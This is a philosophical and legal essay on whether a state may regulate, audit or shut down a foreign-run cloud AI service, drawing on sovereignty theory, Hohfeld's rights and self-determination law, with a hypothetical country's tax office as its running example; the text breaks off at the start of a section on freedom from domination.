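# National control rights over foreign-operated cloud AI systems: sovereignty and self-determination

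## What is a foreign-run cloud AI service, and what would it mean for a state to control it?

A cloud AI service answers questions or carries out tasks on machines that its users don't own. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the assistant of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A user types into an app, which sends the text to a data centre, where a model (the trained system that produces the answer) processes it and returns a reply. Businesses and public offices often use the same model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The service is foreign-run when the company behind it, the provider, operates from another country. The provider's home state, usually the one where it is incorporated and run, governs the service more directly than the user state, where people rely on it.

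User states have begun to set rules for such services, inspect them and turn them off. Two arguments might give them the right to do so. Under the argument from governing capacity, a state may control what it must control in order to govern its domestic affairs. Under the argument from self-determination, a people may control what shapes their common life, because that life is theirs to direct. Whether either argument succeeds is a matter for philosophy and law. The right to control a service is separate from the practical ability to do so, which depends on cables, servers and contracts, and a state can easily have one without the other.

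In a hypothetical country A with 10 million residents, 3 million use a chatbot that a provider runs from country B. A's tax office has built the same model into its enquiry service and uses it to handle 40% of enquiries. The residents use the chatbot on the provider's terms, while the tax office has a contract with the provider and owes taxpayers an answer even when the model isn't working. DeepSeek's privacy policy, for example, does not cover people who reach its models through someone else's application, and it requires the application's developer to tell those people how it treats their data. Under similar terms, A's tax office would also have to answer to taxpayers for a system that someone else runs.

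### The path of one request

Suppose a resident of A asks the chatbot whether the cost of a home office is deductible, and the whole service runs abroad. These parties handle the question on its way out and the answer on its way back:

| Point on the path | Who runs it | What they can see | What they can change or stop | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | The user, plus the company behind the app store | The user sees the whole conversation; the store sees who installs the app | The user can stop at any time; the store can withhold the app | A for the user; for the store, its home state, and A where it trades there |
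| Access network | An internet provider in A | Addresses, packet sizes and timing, but no text | Can slow or drop the connection; cannot edit an answer | A |
| Intermediary network | A traffic company such as Cloudflare | The text, where encryption ends on its machines | Can filter or refuse requests | Its home state, and states where its machines stand |
| Service software | The provider | Text, account and history | Can filter answers, swap the model, close accounts | B |
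| Chips that run the model | The provider, or a cloud company that rents them out | The text, at least in principle | Can halt the computation | The state where the data centre stands, and the owner's home state |

The internet provider is the company A governs most fully, but it sees the least. Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not their length, since an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Chatbots send their answers in pieces as the model produces them, and the sizes of the pieces and the gaps between them form a pattern. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much a listener could learn from this pattern. They put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 models, mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic alone. They projected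 that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic, the classifier would pick out between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. Several providers have since added countermeasures, though none of the three defences the researchers tried stopped the leak completely.

This reveals much less than reading the conversation would. The experiment covered one topic, and a government would have to train its classifier for each subject and model it wanted to monitor. Through the network, A can therefore learn roughly who is asking about what and can block the whole connection, but it cannot correct one bad answer about home offices.

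Many services put an intermediary in front of their own servers to speed up traffic and fend off attacks. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how one such company, Cloudflare, decrypts requests at its first layer, applies each customer's settings in a proxy, and passes requests on to the customer's own server if needed. On November 18, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a configuration file, which made the proxy software fail, and users got error pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), ChatGPT was among the services affected, Claude reportedly had trouble too, and about 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the rest took until early evening. The models themselves could presumably still run throughout,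 which shows that a company can cut people off from a model it neither builds nor hosts, even by accident.

The provider, which operates behind the intermediary, can read the unencrypted text and controls nearly all the details of how the service works. It checks the account, adds standing instructions that the user never sees, may filter the question or the answer, and chooses which version of the model replies. It can change any of this overnight for every user in A without altering anything on A's territory.

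The provider may also pass the text to someone else. In April 2025, South Korea's data protection authority announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and their device and network information to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud platform, without the users' consent, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. Both companies answer to China. If B's provider rented its chips in a third country, that country's government could also halt the service, and A might not know which country it was.

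### Where the model runs

DeepSeek's consumer service is a clear example of a service run wholly abroad. In its December 2025 policy, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP has analysed, the company tells users worldwide that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. A state whose residents use the service can reach little more than the access network, the app stores' local business and the residents themselves.

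Hosting a foreign provider's service in a local data centre may keep only part of its operations in the country. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes where conversations are stored from where the model runs, which is called inference. Eligible organisations can store conversations in ten regions but can keep inference in the region in only three: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, the last with only one model, GPT-5.2. Even then, login checks, request routing and analytics may happen elsewhere. "Europe" means the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, so the machines serving a ministry may well be in a neighbouring state.

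If A's tax office bought such an arrangement, A's officials could enter the building with a warrant, copy what they found and cut the power. They probably could not keep the service running against the provider's will, because the provider, in B, could stop approving logins and leave the local chips idle. The arrangement is also sold to organisations, so A's 3 million ordinary users would still send their questions abroad.

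Other providers offer less choice. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for customers of the company's own API. Inference can run in any available location, which is the default, or only in the United States, which costs 1.1 times as much on current models. Data is stored in the United States either way. Customers can also buy Claude through the big cloud companies. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* gives the example of the European Parliament, which uses Claude through Amazon's cloud to make an archive of 2.1 million documents accessible. This route adds another company that can see or stop a request, and Amazon, like Anthropic, is based in the United States.

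Unlike a cloud service, an open-weight model can run locally without contacting its developer. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish theirs. The technology site BGR points out that someone who installs DeepSeek's model on a laptop sends the company no data, since the program never contacts its servers. If A's tax office ran such a model on its own machines, A's officials could read the enquiries, alter the answers or withdraw the model, but the developer in B could not. The officials would also have to supply the hardware, staff and repairs. If residents ran their own copies at home, there would be no provider for A to give orders to.

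*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to observe a system, decide what to do about it and act. A has at most legal sovereignty over a service run wholly abroad. Having the weights on its own machines would give A a good deal of operational sovereignty.

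### Regulating, auditing and switching off

A state regulates a service by setting rules for it, such as what data it may keep, which answers it must refuse, and whether it must label its output. The state can address these rules to the provider or to people within its own borders, and the second is much easier. For example, it can forbid its tax office to let a model decide anything about a taxpayer.

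Auditing a service means finding out what it does. An auditor can read the provider's documents, send the service test questions, or examine logs and weights on the provider's machines. Anyone with an account can test the service within limits, but examining logs and weights requires the provider's cooperation or physical access to the machines.

Switching off the service can mean several acts with very different reach. A can block the service at its own border by ordering internet providers to drop the traffic. Some of the 3 million would get round this with a VPN, a relay that makes their traffic seem to come from another country, and the tax office's API connection might keep working if it used a different address. A can instead order the provider to withdraw from the country, which would be more thorough if the provider obeyed. Stopping the computation itself would end the service for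 everyone who depended on those machines, in A, B and elsewhere, but only someone with authority over the machines or their operator can do that. A provider can also close a model to all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 to comply with a US order against access by foreign nationals. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

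In practice, a regulator combines these tools. In February 2025, South Korea's authority recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it brought the app into line with Korean privacy law. DeepSeek agreed and the app was removed from local app stores, but it still worked for people who had already downloaded it (Fortune, 2025). The authority could only advise them to be careful, but its inspection changed the service. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek introduced age checks during the inspection, and in April the authority recommended that the company delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine and appoint a representative in Korea.

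### Sovereignty, self-determination and jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its independence from other states. Scassa (2023), in *Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a justification that states give for governing AI even though the technology crosses borders. Scassa also discusses the political scientist Peter Russell's view that sovereignty is a claim to be the highest source of legitimate power over a people and a territory, rather than a plain fact. The claim can fail because nobody can make it effective or because it lacks a moral basis, so Country A could have an excellent moral case but no effective control.

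Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and govern its common life. External self-determination concerns the people's standing towards the rest of the world, above all whether to form an independent state, join another or be free of foreign rule. Internal self-determination concerns how the people governs itself within a state, including its political institutions and its economic, social and cultural development. A dispute over a chatbot will nearly always concern internal self-determination. A people need not be the whole population of a state. Scassa describes Indigenous communities that seek control over data as part of their self-determination, and such a community may want protection from the national government as much as from a foreign company.

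Jurisdiction is a state's authority over particular persons and acts. It includes the authority to make rules that apply to them (jurisdiction to prescribe) and the authority to compel compliance (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may normally enforce its rules only on its own territory. For example, state A's parliament might validly pass a law about what a chatbot hosted in state B tells A's residents, but A's police still could not go to B and shut down the server.

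### What "a right to control" can mean

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed that people use the word "right" for several different legal relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), someone has a liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. They have a claim if and only if another party owes them a duty, and a power if and only if they can change their own or another's legal relations, as a ship's captain does by giving a sailor an order.

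If A's right to block the chatbot is a liberty, A wrongs nobody by blocking it. But that liberty alone does not impose duties on others. The provider may be equally at liberty to offer its service through another address, and B has no duty to help A.

To audit the provider's own machines, A needs either a claim, which puts the provider under a duty to open its records, or a legal power to impose that duty. In the Korean case, DeepSeek also held a power in Hohfeld's sense, because it could place itself under a duty by accepting the authority's recommendations. If it accepted them within ten days, Korean law would treat its acceptance as equivalent to a formal correction order, and the company would have to report on what it had done.

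Legal power is also distinct from practical power. State A's law may validly require the provider to withdraw, but a provider in state B may ignore it if A cannot enforce it there. An engineer at Cloudflare, meanwhile, can interrupt many chatbots for an afternoon without any legal right to do so.

Hohfeld's remaining relation is immunity, which a party has when another lacks the power to change its legal position. Immunity matters most to the tax office. A's liberty to ban the model does not give the tax office a claim to keep receiving it. The provider or B would have to owe A a duty of supply, perhaps under a contract or a treaty. If B can cancel that duty through its own law, A has a claim without an immunity, and 40% of its tax enquiries depend on B not using that power.

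## Does a state's task of governing give it authority over an AI service run from abroad?

State A's tax office has to answer taxpayers whether or not a company in state B keeps its model running. The argument from governing capacity holds that A may control the service because, without some control, it can't carry out tasks like this one. Governments usually make this argument in terms of sovereignty, but the word has several meanings, and a state can be sovereign in one sense but not in others.

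### Four meanings of sovereignty

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four kinds of sovereignty. One of them, interdependence sovereignty, is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. State A relies on this ability when it orders internet providers to drop the chatbot's traffic and hopes the block will work. Interdependence sovereignty concerns only ability. Krasner notes that nobody disputes states' right to manage their borders, and the worry is that globalisation has left them unable to do so.

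Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state and officials' ability to regulate what people do there. A state exercises it when it gives orders to its internet providers or forbids its tax office to let an AI model decide a case. Weak borders tend to weaken domestic sovereignty. For example, a state that can't keep illegal drugs out will probably struggle to control their use.

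Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. (Krasner prefers "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with the idea.) A private company can breach it, since Krasner's examples include the bondholders' committees that regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century. B's provider would come close to a breach if its terms of use settled which taxpayers the office could help. Influence alone does not breach it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies the four meanings to AI policy but uses this one more loosely, to include the fear that foreign models will shape how a country sees itself. It mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo as disputed between Japan and South Korea,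 which contradicted Seoul's position and spurred Korean work on domestic models. Seoul had reason to object, but GPT-4 held no authority in Korea, so on Krasner's definition it did not breach Korea's Westphalian sovereignty.

A state has international legal sovereignty when other states recognise it as an independent territory that can make agreements. State A would rely on this recognition to negotiate a treaty under which state B let A's auditors into a data centre or halted a model at A's request. If A's agents stopped the machines without B's agreement, they would be exercising A's authority in B's territory and breaching B's Westphalian sovereignty. A does not need sovereignty to audit a model by sending it test questions from an ordinary account.

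A state can have some of the four kinds of sovereignty without having the others. Members of the European Union used their international legal sovereignty to sign away some of their Westphalian sovereignty, while Zaire in the 1990s kept its international recognition without effective government at home. A good argument that state A has domestic authority over a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that A may exercise authority inside state B.

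### The argument and its weak premise

The argument from governing capacity runs as follows:

1. A state must secure its residents' basic rights, keep order and run public services.
2. A service run from abroad can affect how well the state does these things.
3. Whoever bears a task holds the powers needed to carry it out.
4. So the state has authority over the service, in proportion to the service's effect on those tasks.

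Some libertarians would remove public services from the first premise, but few people reject the rest of it. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that relying on foreign APIs for jobs such as translation or speech recognition can compromise a state's autonomy, and the second premise requires only that this can happen. A would have to show how much a given service matters.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is false as it stands. Searching the neighbours' houses might help a night watchman guard a warehouse, but the job doesn't give the watchman the power to search them. Defenders of the premise need to explain why a state's tasks give it powers when a watchman's don't, and how far those powers go.

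### Theories that rest authority on what states do

Taylor's *Territorial Jurisdiction* uses the term functionalism for the view that a state's territorial rights rest solely on its success in performing its morally required functions. The version most useful here comes from Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), which holds that everyone has a limited obligation to help ensure that all persons have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. Nobody has a right to be free of coercion that merely makes them meet this obligation. A body that makes, applies and enforces the law in a territory is therefore morally justified in doing so if it does a credible job of protecting the basic rights of everyone under its power, respects those rights in the process, and did not wrongly depose a legitimate predecessor.

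This justification doesn't depend on consent, so the provider can't defeat A's claim just by pointing out that it never agreed to A's laws. But Buchanan distinguishes legitimacy, which is justification for imposing rules, from political authority, which adds a right to be obeyed. If A had only legitimacy, a provider that ignored A's rule might act badly without wronging A. Buchanan thinks that virtually no government has the right to be obeyed, and that it matters little whether one does. So "authority" in the argument's conclusion should mean that A may make and enforce rules for the service, and it need not mean that the provider owes A obedience.

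Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, clarifies how far a state's powers reach by separating what insiders and outsiders owe an institution. Suppose justice requires two people to share a fund equally. They may disagree about what counts as half, so an institution can do justice between them only if both accept its supervision and everybody else leaves its work alone. The two sharers are insiders, because the institution exists to settle their claims. Outsiders, wherever they live, owe it only the duty not to undermine it. Waldron's example is French officials' conduct after French agents bombed the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour in 1985. The officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Most people would call such obstruction wrong, although the officials in Paris had never lived under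 New Zealand's laws or promised to keep them.

A foreign provider can be both insider and outsider. In a footnote, Waldron considers a French company temporarily doing business in New Zealand. If the rules of private international law assign a dispute involving the company to a New Zealand court, and the court decides justly, the company has a duty of justice to accept the result. By the same reasoning, B's provider should accept A's supervision of its dealings with customers in A, and for everything else it need only refrain from sabotage. A's task therefore gives it power to settle claims among the people it does justice between, but no general power over whatever would make the task easier, a limit that the third premise lacked.

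*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that the distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless it is supported by a theory of fairness, which holds that people who benefit from a scheme should do their share in it. Adding fairness would make little difference to A's claim over a provider that bills customers in A and depends on A's courts to collect payment, but it would weaken A's claim over a free chatbot whose owner takes nothing from A except, perhaps, the text users enter.

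Waldron's reasoning, which lets A supervise the service now, also gives A and B a reason to agree on common rules, though a government keen on control may not like this. Following Kant, Waldron argues that people should first set up common institutions with their neighbours, because conflicts with neighbours are the most frequent and dangerous. That settlement is provisional, and the legal framework has to widen as people deal with others further away. A chatbot in B that serves 3 million people in A involves such dealings.

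In *Nations, states, and territory*, Stilz accepts part of the functional view. On this account, a state has rights to territory if it effectively runs a system of property law there, its subjects have a legitimate claim to live there, its law protects basic rights and provides for political participation, and it is not a usurper. Some other body could run a legal system and protect rights, but occupancy and participation tie the territorial right to a particular population, which brings the account closer to theories of self-determination.

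That difference matters because critics of functionalism ask what happens when an outsider would govern better. In the standard case, which Taylor calls an ideal takeover, one state takes another's territory without violence and governs it justly. If only performance counts, the newcomer seems to gain the right to rule. A small-scale case would be a provider in B that answered A's tax enquiries more accurately than A's own staff. Under what Taylor calls the maximising version of functionalism, rights go to whoever delivers justice best, so A's right to control its enquiry service would weaken as providers' models improved. Under the threshold version, a state that governs well enough keeps its rights even if a rival would do better. The argument from governing capacity needs the threshold version, which lets A hire the provider for its accuracy and still decide what counts as a correct answer.

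### The tax office and the private user

Suppose A's tax office gets 50,000 enquiries in the month before the filing deadline. The model handles 40% of them, or 20,000. The provider then switches, without notice, to a new version that gets 5% of answers wrong, and 1,000 taxpayers act on bad advice from their own government.

To prevent this, A needs warning of changes, a chance to test each version, a record of the answers, and staff who can take over. It can get all four by ordering its own tax office to keep such staff and to sign only a contract that includes the other three. A's authority over this use is almost complete, but nearly all of it is authority over the office, and the provider can still refuse the contract.

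Suppose a resident asks the chatbot the same question at home and gets the same wrong answer. A has an interest here too, because correcting mistaken returns costs money. But the resident can check the answer with the tax office, and A can publish the correct rule where people will find it. A therefore has a weak case for dictating what the chatbot tells private users about home offices.

A can have a stronger claim to authority over the provider for private uses of the service than for public ones. Suppose the provider secretly passed residents' chats to another company, as South Korea's regulator found DeepSeek had done. Users couldn't see this happening, so advising them wouldn't solve the problem. A would have to protect them, and only the provider could stop the transfers while keeping the service open. A's claim is weaker in the tax office's case, where A can do most of what it needs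 at home.

The argument's premises support authority in proportion to *need*, not *effect*, so its conclusion needs correcting. Need depends on the size of the effect and on what A could do about it by other means. Authority in proportion to effect alone would give A sweeping power over any service that became popular.

Controlling people at home might be enough for State A. It could forbid residents to type personal details into the chatbot, but enforcing this would require monitoring what they typed, which would be worse for their privacy than most chatbots are. It could also order its internet providers to block the service. A block uses only domestic authority and stops most of the harm, so a sceptic can argue that A never strictly needs authority over the chatbot's provider.

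A block would take the service away from 3 million people over a fault that the provider might fix in a day, so the sceptic is right only if stopping the harm is all that counts. On Buchanan's account, A has its powers in order to protect those people, so it has to consider their loss when it chooses how to stop the harm. It makes more sense to let A tell the provider to stop the transfers or leave. A has a good moral reason to make that rule, though whether its law can validly bind a company with no office in A is a separate question about jurisdiction.

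### Would the same argument cover newspapers and interest rates?

Suppose B's central bank raises its interest rate from 3% to 5%. Money leaves A, A's currency falls, and A's government pays more to borrow. This could damage A's public services more than any chatbot could. If A has authority over whatever affects its ability to govern, it seems to have authority over B's central bank, which is absurd.

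The night watchman's version of the third premise does lead to that conclusion, but Waldron's doesn't, because B's bank makes no decision about the claims of A's residents against one another or against the bank. The bank owes A's institutions only the outsider's duty, and raising a rate to control inflation in B is not sabotage. A owes B's institutions the same duty. A keeps its power at home, where it can regulate its own banks and perhaps restrict the movement of capital. Krasner draws the same distinction using monetary policy, where international capital flows may reduce a government's control without affecting its authority.

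The provider, by contrast, deals directly with people in A, taking their text and sending them answers. A's claim covers those dealings but not what the provider decides in B about its staff, its investors or the size of its next model, even where those decisions affect A more than the dealings do.

Newspapers are harder to distinguish from AI services, because a foreign newspaper also deals directly with its readers. If a newspaper in state B has a million online subscribers in state A, A may apply its rules on fraud and personal data to the subscriptions, but it may not suppress the newspaper for making the finance minister unpopular. Buchanan's second condition rules out protecting rights by means that violate them, and keeping ministers popular is not one of a state's functions. For the same reasons, A may not suppress a chatbot for giving an unflattering answer about the minister.

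The objection is partly right. The argument gives A no special power over AI, and where a chatbot does what a newspaper does, A has no more authority over it than over the newspaper. But rivals and readers can find a newspaper's mistakes, while a chatbot's wrong answer may reach only one person. That is a reason to let A test the service and require records of faults, but a poor reason to let A write the answers. Governments may go further than testing. Scassa cites the law professors Anupam Chander and Haochen Sun, who call digital sovereignty "both necessary and dangerous" and point out that it can give governments new tools for surveillance and an opportunity for protectionism.

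### Can A complain of a dependence it chose?

A's tax office chose to build its enquiry service on a foreign model, so a critic might say that A must accept the consequences. Krasner's account of agreements between rulers partly supports this view. Rulers often compromise their own state's autonomy by contract because they expect to gain, and Krasner distinguishes this from coercion and imposition, which leave at least one side worse off. By that test the tax office's deal was voluntary, so A can't call it a violation of sovereignty. If A cancels early, it should pay whatever the contract requires.

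But the argument from governing capacity is based on the duties A still has, so it applies even if A has no complaint. A still owes a correct answer to a taxpayer who asks about a home office, and its officials had no power to sign that duty away. The 3 million private users are a separate case because each of them chose the service without any decision by the state.

A's original choice also doesn't cover everything that follows. Singh and Sengupta point out that updates and links to outside services can gradually bring in foreign dependencies that a system didn't have at first. Yew and colleagues compare the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the American and British oil companies that contracted for exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The control those oil companies gained challenged the host countries' sovereignty over their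 territory. Yew and colleagues admit that the parallel is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to supply one. This difference probably weakens A's case for overriding its contract, since a tax office can switch to another model, though with some difficulty, while a country can't replace an oilfield.

Some dependence may be sensible in any case. Singh and Sengupta model a planner who chooses a level of openness *O*, from 0 for complete self-reliance to 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as *O* rises, and exposes the country to a cost of *pO*. The planner puts weight α on sovereignty and 1 − α on the benefits of openness, and multiplies the exposure cost by λ, a measure of sensitivity to risk. The best level is where one more unit of openness adds as much benefit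 as cost:

(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*, so *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. With invented values of α = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and λ = 1, the best openness is 0.25 if *p* is 1, and 0.75 if *p* is 0.5. Cheaper exposure makes more openness worthwhile. A power to set terms for foreign providers is one thing that could make exposure cheaper, so a state that expects to keep this power can reasonably depend on them more. A's reliance on the chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it meant to give the power up.

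### What if A governs badly?

If a state's powers come from its tasks, a government that abuses or neglects those tasks should have fewer powers. On Buchanan's test, a government is legitimate only if it does a credible job of protecting basic rights. This bar is meant to be low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* lists Buchanan among those who define legitimacy as minimal justice, and it warns against blurring the distinction between legitimacy and justice in general. Buchanan also requires democratic authorisation wherever possible.

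Any single threshold causes problems, as Taylor shows for a state's rights against outside interference. A high threshold gives flawed but tolerable states too little protection, while a low one gives too much to governments that keep order by brutal means. Taylor proposes that states lose protection by degrees, much as a person who threatens others becomes liable to more force as the threat gets worse. A state might forfeit its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against military occupation. Even when a state has forfeited a right, interference may be wrong for other reasons, such as harm to bystanders.

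Taylor's graded approach concerns what outsiders may do to an unjust state, but it also suits what such a state may demand of a provider. If state A jails its critics, it has no authority to collect chat logs that would help it find more critics. But its rule that the tax office must check the model's answers still protects taxpayers, and the provider has as much reason as before to cooperate.

Incompetence affects a state's authority differently from cruelty. Waldron holds that nobody has a duty to support an institution that is incapable of doing justice, however good its intentions. If state A demanded the provider's test records but had nobody who could understand them, its task of governing would give it little claim to them until it hired someone who could or borrowed experts from another state.

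A state's good record doesn't excuse a bad order either. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong? (2021)* criticises Stilz's later view that legitimate states have a right to do wrong, and denies that an individual's right to do wrong extends to violating others' rights. A decent government that closed a chatbot to punish its owner for their politics would need a better defence than its general decency.

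A state's failure to govern affects its legal standing much less than its moral claim to authority. *Recognition organized hypocrisy once again* observes that many universally recognised states lack effective government at home. A regime that has lost its moral claim to supervise anyone may still sign treaties, pass laws and formally demand chat logs from a foreign AI provider.

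## Does a people's right to self-determination give it that authority?

A's people might object to the chatbot even if A's government could do all its work without controlling it. Suppose the provider in B makes the model decline questions about A's war of independence because users elsewhere find the subject inflammatory. No public service suffers, but a company that answers to nobody in A has decided what 3 million residents can discuss with a chatbot they use every day. The argument from self-determination, unlike the argument from governing capacity, might give A's people control over that decision.

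### The legal right

In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Under Article 1 of both, all peoples may freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. The Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, a statement of basic principles of international law, adds that peoples may do this without external interference and that every state has a duty to respect this right. Read on its own, this wording could cover a foreign chatbot that changes how A's children learn history.

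The right belongs to peoples, but the covenants don't define "a people". A's government will usually speak for A's people, but others may try to as well. Ethnic and religious minorities often cite the right as grounds for secession, according to *General recommendation XXI on the right to self-determination* (1996) by CERD, the UN committee on racial discrimination.

The third paragraph of Article 1 requires the parties to the covenants to promote and respect the right to self-determination. Only states are parties, so the provider has no duty under the article, however much its model affects A. If B's government ordered the provider to make the model argue for A's union with B, A's people would have a complaint against B. If the provider did so on its own initiative, they would have to complain that B had failed to restrain it, and lawyers disagree about how far a state must control what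 its companies do abroad.

The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984), which interprets Article 1 of the civil and political covenant, describes peoples' self-determination as necessary for effectively guaranteeing individual human rights. But the committee held in *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990) that individuals can't use its complaints procedure to claim a breach of a people's right to self-determination.

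The most important recent case concerned territory. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent three years later. In February 2019 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on the separation. According to the case report *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the Court concluded that the decolonisation of Mauritius was incomplete because Britain had made the separation a condition of independence. *Self-Determination, the Chagos Advisory Opinion and the Chagossians* (2019) explains that the Court found a breach of customary international law, which binds states even where they have signed no treaty.

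Several judges wanted to go further. One argued in a separate opinion (ICJ, 2019) that self-determination is a norm of *jus cogens*, a rule so basic that states can't contract out of it. That status might help A if its government had signed away a whole field of policy to B, but it wouldn't extend the duty to private companies.

The right's scope outside decolonisation is less clear. The international lawyer Klabbers (2019) thinks the Court limited it to decolonisation, with a small exception for gross oppression. On this reading, a people in any other setting mostly has a right to a serious hearing when a decision affects its fate. A's people could then insist that B's government listen to them before changing its law on AI exports, but not that it do what they want. The wording of Article 1 has no such limit, so A might defend a broader right. But that right would also bind only states,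 so A has to rely on moral argument for a claim against the provider itself.

### Groups whose culture shapes their members' lives

In *National Self-Determination*, the philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990) ask which groups have a moral claim to govern themselves. Supporters of the football club Tottenham Hotspur plainly don't, but what they call encompassing groups might. An encompassing group has a common culture that covers many important parts of life, and people who grow up in the group take on that culture. Membership depends partly on mutual recognition, matters to how members see themselves, and comes from belonging rather than achievement. The group is also too large for all its members to know one another. Nations often fit this description, and so do some religious groups and social classes.

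The argument starts from individuals, who live well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits and relationships. Their culture largely determines which ones are open to them. If the culture decays or others hold it in contempt, its members have fewer good options and less self-respect. Political independence sometimes protects against this. The members are best placed to judge when they need independence, so a group that forms a substantial majority in a territory should decide whether the territory becomes a state.

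A is already a state, so it doesn't need that particular right. But Margalit and Raz derive the right from the wider value of self-government, which includes a group's control over its social and economic environment, within the proper limits of politics. They don't take up poorer countries' complaints about multinational companies, but they say their conclusions provide part of the grounds for settling those complaints.

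On this view, the provider's rules matter to A when they affect A's culture or standing. A model that ridicules A's main religion, or handles A's language so badly that pupils switch to B's, gives A's people a reason to act, but an hourly limit on each user's questions does not. A would also have to show that control helps. If A closed the chatbot without offering a replacement, pupils might learn less in either language.

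Margalit and Raz also require a group to exercise its right for the right reasons. Katanga, a mineral-rich province of the Congo, could not claim self-determination merely to keep its uranium mines to itself. By the same reasoning, A could not invoke its culture to hand the chatbot market to a local company. They would rather have an impartial tribunal decide whether a group should govern itself, but they see no prospect of one that could enforce its decisions. If states set up a credible international body to hear complaints about AI services, A would have less reason to judge its own case.

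Maguire (2024) argues in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* that people in an intrinsically valuable relationship are owed autonomy out of respect, and that co-nationals have such a relationship. This gives co-nationals a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. On this view, A would have to prove interference in a collective affair rather than that control makes its culture flourish. That is easy when the provider changes what the tax office tells the public, but difficult when a resident asks the chatbot for a recipe.

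### Institutions that people see as their own

Many states contain several cultures, so an account of self-determination based on culture has trouble explaining why all of a state's citizens should jointly control anything. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz starts from political cooperation instead. Citizens have a shared political will when they intend to take part together in a political enterprise and endorse certain higher-order policies about how to run it. They are collectively self-determining when their institutions reliably match that will and they are free to deliberate about it.

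Stilz gives the example of an academic department. Its members often disagree about whom to hire, but they accept a common procedure. If the dean overruled their decision, Stilz would feel disrespected even if the dean imposed the candidate Stilz preferred.

The tax office's case is similar. Suppose A's parliament requires the office to tell everyone who disputes a tax bill how to appeal, and the provider then adds a rule that its model must steer users away from legal disputes. The provider's rule might be wiser, since a model can get legal advice wrong, but A's people can still object that they had already decided the matter by a procedure they accept. Their objection supports a right to restore the parliament's rule within the enquiry service or to replace the provider, but not a right to decide how the model handles legal disputes in B.

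The account gives A much less authority over private use. When a resident asks the chatbot about the war of independence and it declines to answer, none of A's institutions has lost control of a decision. Stilz also defends the right of associations to decide things that affect outsiders. Harvard's rejection of 35,315 applicants in 2016 certainly affected their lives, but Stilz doesn't think they should have had a vote on admissions. Justice limits what Harvard may do, for example by forbidding racial discrimination, but Harvard may choose within those limits. A provider could make the same argument about its own rules. On that view, A may stop the chatbot from defrauding users or discriminating against them, but it has no general claim to approve the provider's editorial choices.

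On Stilz's account, self-determination requires free deliberation but not democracy, since a people could authorise a constitutional monarchy as long as it kept some means of reform. If a government ordered the chatbot not to discuss the government's record, the order would damage the freedom that makes a shared will worth respecting, so the government couldn't justify it by appealing to self-determination.

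Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, objects that accounts like Stilz's turn into either nationalism or voluntarism. If a common culture explains why these citizens share a will, the account is nationalist. If only their willingness explains it, it's hard to say why a dissenting minority must go along. Stilz replies that neighbours have to share institutions, because nobody can enforce property rights and contracts for each household separately. That reply fits courts and taxes better than chatbots, since one resident can use B's model while the neighbours avoid it. A's majority therefore has a weaker case for imposing its choice of chatbot than for imposing its tax code.

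### Freedom from domination

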